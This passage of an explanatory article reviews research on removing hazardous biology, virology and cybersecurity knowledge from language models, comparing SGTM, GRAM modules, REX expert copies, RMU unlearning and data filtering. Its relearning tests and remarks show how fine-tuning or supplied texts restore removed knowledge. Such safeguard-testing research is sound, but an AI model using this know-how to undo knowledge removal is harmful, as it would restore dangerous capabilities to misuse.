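Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers the better trade-off. At any given loss on harmless subjects during training, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than the filtered models did. The choice is less clear for finished models, which are what developers release. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM left less knowledge of biology (1% rather than 5%), but also less knowledge of the neighbouring subjects (62% rather than 93%). That seems a lot to give up unless the last few percent of biology matter a great deal, which they might, because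 larger models can learn more from the few texts that a filter misses.

The relearning test gave clearer results. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it did as well on biology as the ordinary model. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million word pieces of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models needed 92 million each. To check that SGTM had not just produced a worse model that learned slowly, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match SGTM on general subjects. SGTM still slowed relearning about as much as the weak filter. But the SGTM model improved faster on biology at first, so some of the knowledge may have been removed only superficially.

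SGTM is attractive partly because the developer could keep the complete model for trusted users, but in the main experiment that model was poor at biology. An ordinary model could have reached the same level with 15% of its training. Letting biology articles change more of the shared weights raised that figure to 70%, but the model then kept more biology after the deletion, 12% instead of 1%. There is therefore some trade-off between a good complete model and thorough removal.

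### One module for each field

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). In each layer, they put a small extra MLP, or module, for each sensitive field alongside the main MLP. The combined output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_i$ is the module for field $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model. No router chooses between the modules. The labels decide which ones are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards.

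When the model trains on virology text, it uses the core and the virology module. The module learns from every batch of this text, but in the main experiments the core learned from only about half of the batches. On some general text, the researchers switch on a module at random so that the core works about equally well with or without it.

How often the core learns from sensitive text matters a lot. Roland and colleagues varied this frequency in a small model trained on children's stories. They measured the results with the compute ratio, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model.

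| How often the core learns from sensitive stories | General stories | Themes kept | Themes removed | Themes removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The separation is sharper if the core never learns from these stories, but the model gets worse at everything it is supposed to keep. Letting the core always learn from them makes the model better overall, but a little fine-tuning then almost completely restores the removed themes. The main experiment on stories used a setting of 30%, and its results were very close to those of filtering. It scored 0.77 on the removed themes and 0.86 after relearning, while filtering scored 0.78 and 0.87. Unlearning after training scored 0.84, which rose to 0.98 after relearning.

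The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. The four separate fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Together they made up only about 1% of the text, a more realistic share than in the Wikipedia experiment. GRAM again nearly matched filtering, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it removed, including after relearning. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations compared would have taken five times as much computation.

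Switching off one module removes knowledge of one field and spares the others. The model therefore shows double dissociations, and these reflect separate parts because the researchers built those parts into it. No source cited here makes this comparison to double dissociations, and the comparison does not show whether ordinary training would have produced such parts.

GRAM had its biggest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as harmless. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it. With all the modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive fields, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

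Even a model that never saw a subject can score well above zero, so a ratio of 0.60 does not necessarily mean the removal was poor. In another of their experiments, a model half the size that had never trained on the removed fields scored 0.61. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that GRAM with half the labels came close to matching a model that never saw the material.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and with both methods, performance on the removed fields fell further behind as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more field-specific knowledge, which they lack if they never read about the field.

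Larger models also resisted relearning better, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the test used about half a million word pieces at every size. The training data on each field grew from about 2.4 million word pieces for the smallest model to about 250 million for the largest, so the test text fell from roughly 22% of the original amount to 0.2%. An attacker trying to restore a larger model's knowledge would presumably use more text. The trend also relies on single runs for the two largest sizes, and the researchers changed a detail of the training procedure at 5 billion weights, which made GRAM's score on the field it kept unusually high.

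A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. It trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each field. Adapters worked well one at a time, but performance generally fell when several were used together. GRAM's modules could be combined without much loss. Adapters also did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

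These experiments separate a few broad fields. According to Roland and colleagues, the method of Ghosal and colleagues (2026) instead confines many individual facts to weights that a developer can later delete. The removable facts also train the shared weights, which GRAM partly prevents, and Ghosal and colleagues tested their method at only one model size. Shilov and colleagues tried a variant of SGTM that closely resembled earlier work by Ghosal and colleagues, and it separated biology from other subjects less well than either filter did. But biology is a broad subject, and a method designed for single facts might still suit a short list of dangerous details.

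### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require a developer to train a model from the beginning. Jin and colleagues designed REX for mixture-of-experts models that already exist. It has four steps:

1. Find the experts in each layer that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text, using the difference

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}},$$

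where $f_i$ is how often the router picks expert $i$. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals by multiplying them by a number between 0.3 and 0.7.

2. Continue training. General text can use and change only the original experts, while hazardous text can change only the copies. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.

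3. Delete the copies, then use RMU to disrupt the hazardous knowledge that remains in the other weights.

4. Before release, put the copies back, fine-tune the complete model on general instructions, and delete the copies again.

Jin and colleagues describe this as relocating knowledge into the new experts, but in four of their six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, REX was more like backing up the knowledge than moving it. In those experiments, they kept the copies fixed during the second step, so the copies could not learn anything new. The copies preserved what the original experts had known, while the originals were weakened and then retrained on general text.

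The copies hold much of the hazardous biology knowledge. After the third step, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on the hazardous biology questions with the copies in place and 32.4% without them. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered the score to 64.3%. As a control, the researchers deleted randomly chosen experts instead, and the score stayed at about 79%, so the drop was not simply due to having fewer experts.

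But RMU had already disrupted the rest of the model before the deletion, so the drop from 80.8% to 32.4% can't be attributed to deletion alone. The table shows the effect of each step separately.

| Hazardous biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU on the original model, no deletion | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
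| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Deletion alone left the models with most of their hazardous knowledge. In Qwen3.5, it lowered the score by about 20 points, and RMU then lowered it by another 30. Deletion's measured effect depends on the order, since RMU alone would have lowered the score by 42 points, leaving deletion to add only 9. The copies were enough to answer nearly all the questions, but the rest of the network, including the attention layers that the second step never changes, still held much of the same knowledge.

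Jin and colleagues report that removing the copies from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on MMLU, the general exam, by less than 3 points. But the other steps had already lowered the score, and the total drop from the original model was 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Some losses were larger and less expected. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 lowered its score on school-level mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, though fine-tuning later brought it back to 69.9%.

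### Training before and after release

REX's most important advantage over ordinary unlearning is that more of the removal survives further training, but the main result depends on when that training takes place. In the fourth step, the developer fine-tunes the model with the copies attached. Any hazardous knowledge that the training revives or strengthens can collect in the copies, which the developer deletes before release. Someone who downloads the released model does not have the copies, so their training changes only the remaining weights.

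Jin and colleagues tested both situations, starting from the same cleaned-up model and using the same 250 million word pieces of general text. The last row shows the results of using RMU without deleting any experts.

| Hazardous biology score after further training | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies attached during training, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Copies deleted before training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
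| RMU only | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The second row is more relevant to the safety of an open-weight model. Qwen3.5 regained 60% of what it had lost, even though the training text left out the life sciences. The first row is useful to a developer who needs to fine-tune a model before publishing it. But a user could fine-tune the published model again, and the researchers did not test how much the model would then regain.

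In the second row, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 score almost exactly the same after further training as after deletion without RMU, 62.9% and 64.3%. The simplest explanation is that the training undid the RMU step and left the effect of the deletion intact. This would fit the earlier evidence that RMU mostly blocks access to knowledge. Gemma 4 fits this explanation less well, since it ended up about 15 points below its score after deletion alone.

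The removal of cybersecurity knowledge lasted better. The three models finished between 27.3% and 34.0% when the copies were attached during training, and all finished at about 36% when the copies were deleted first. There was less knowledge to remove, however, because the original models scored only 51–59%.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model only on general text, so none of these figures measures whether someone could deliberately restore the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues did fine-tune their models on the removed subjects. If harmless training can bring back more than half of the lost biology, training on hazardous texts would probably bring back more. REX also had a harder task than SGTM and GRAM, because the knowledge had already spread through the model before REX was applied. When Jin and colleagues applied SGTM's basic masking rule to the expanded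 Intern-S2, deleting the copies left the hazardous score at 68.4%, and their additional techniques lowered it only to 64.3%.

### Limits and use in released models

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method can separate them. They also do not know whether their results hold for models with many more than 5 billion weights, or whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation. The REX results suggest that leaving the removable parts attached during later training may help, though nobody seems to have tried this with GRAM.

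Even perfect removal would not stop an attacker from supplying the missing information. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, warns that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, because people can fine-tune them on the relevant texts or put those texts in a prompt. O'Brien argues that a robust solution would also have to prevent a model from learning the material later or reasoning about it when a user provides it. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. Removal offers less protection as models get better at reasoning from documents in a prompt.

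Some developers already filter their pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Shilov and colleagues list Meta, Google and Anthropic as also filtering pretraining data, though not necessarily for the same purpose. Outsiders find it hard to judge how thorough this filtering is. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies reveal very little about their training data.

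*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Anthropic's work with the research group AE Studio on GRAM, a method that uses removable modules, and calls the results preliminary. None of Anthropic's production models uses the method, and the company is not sure that any ever will.
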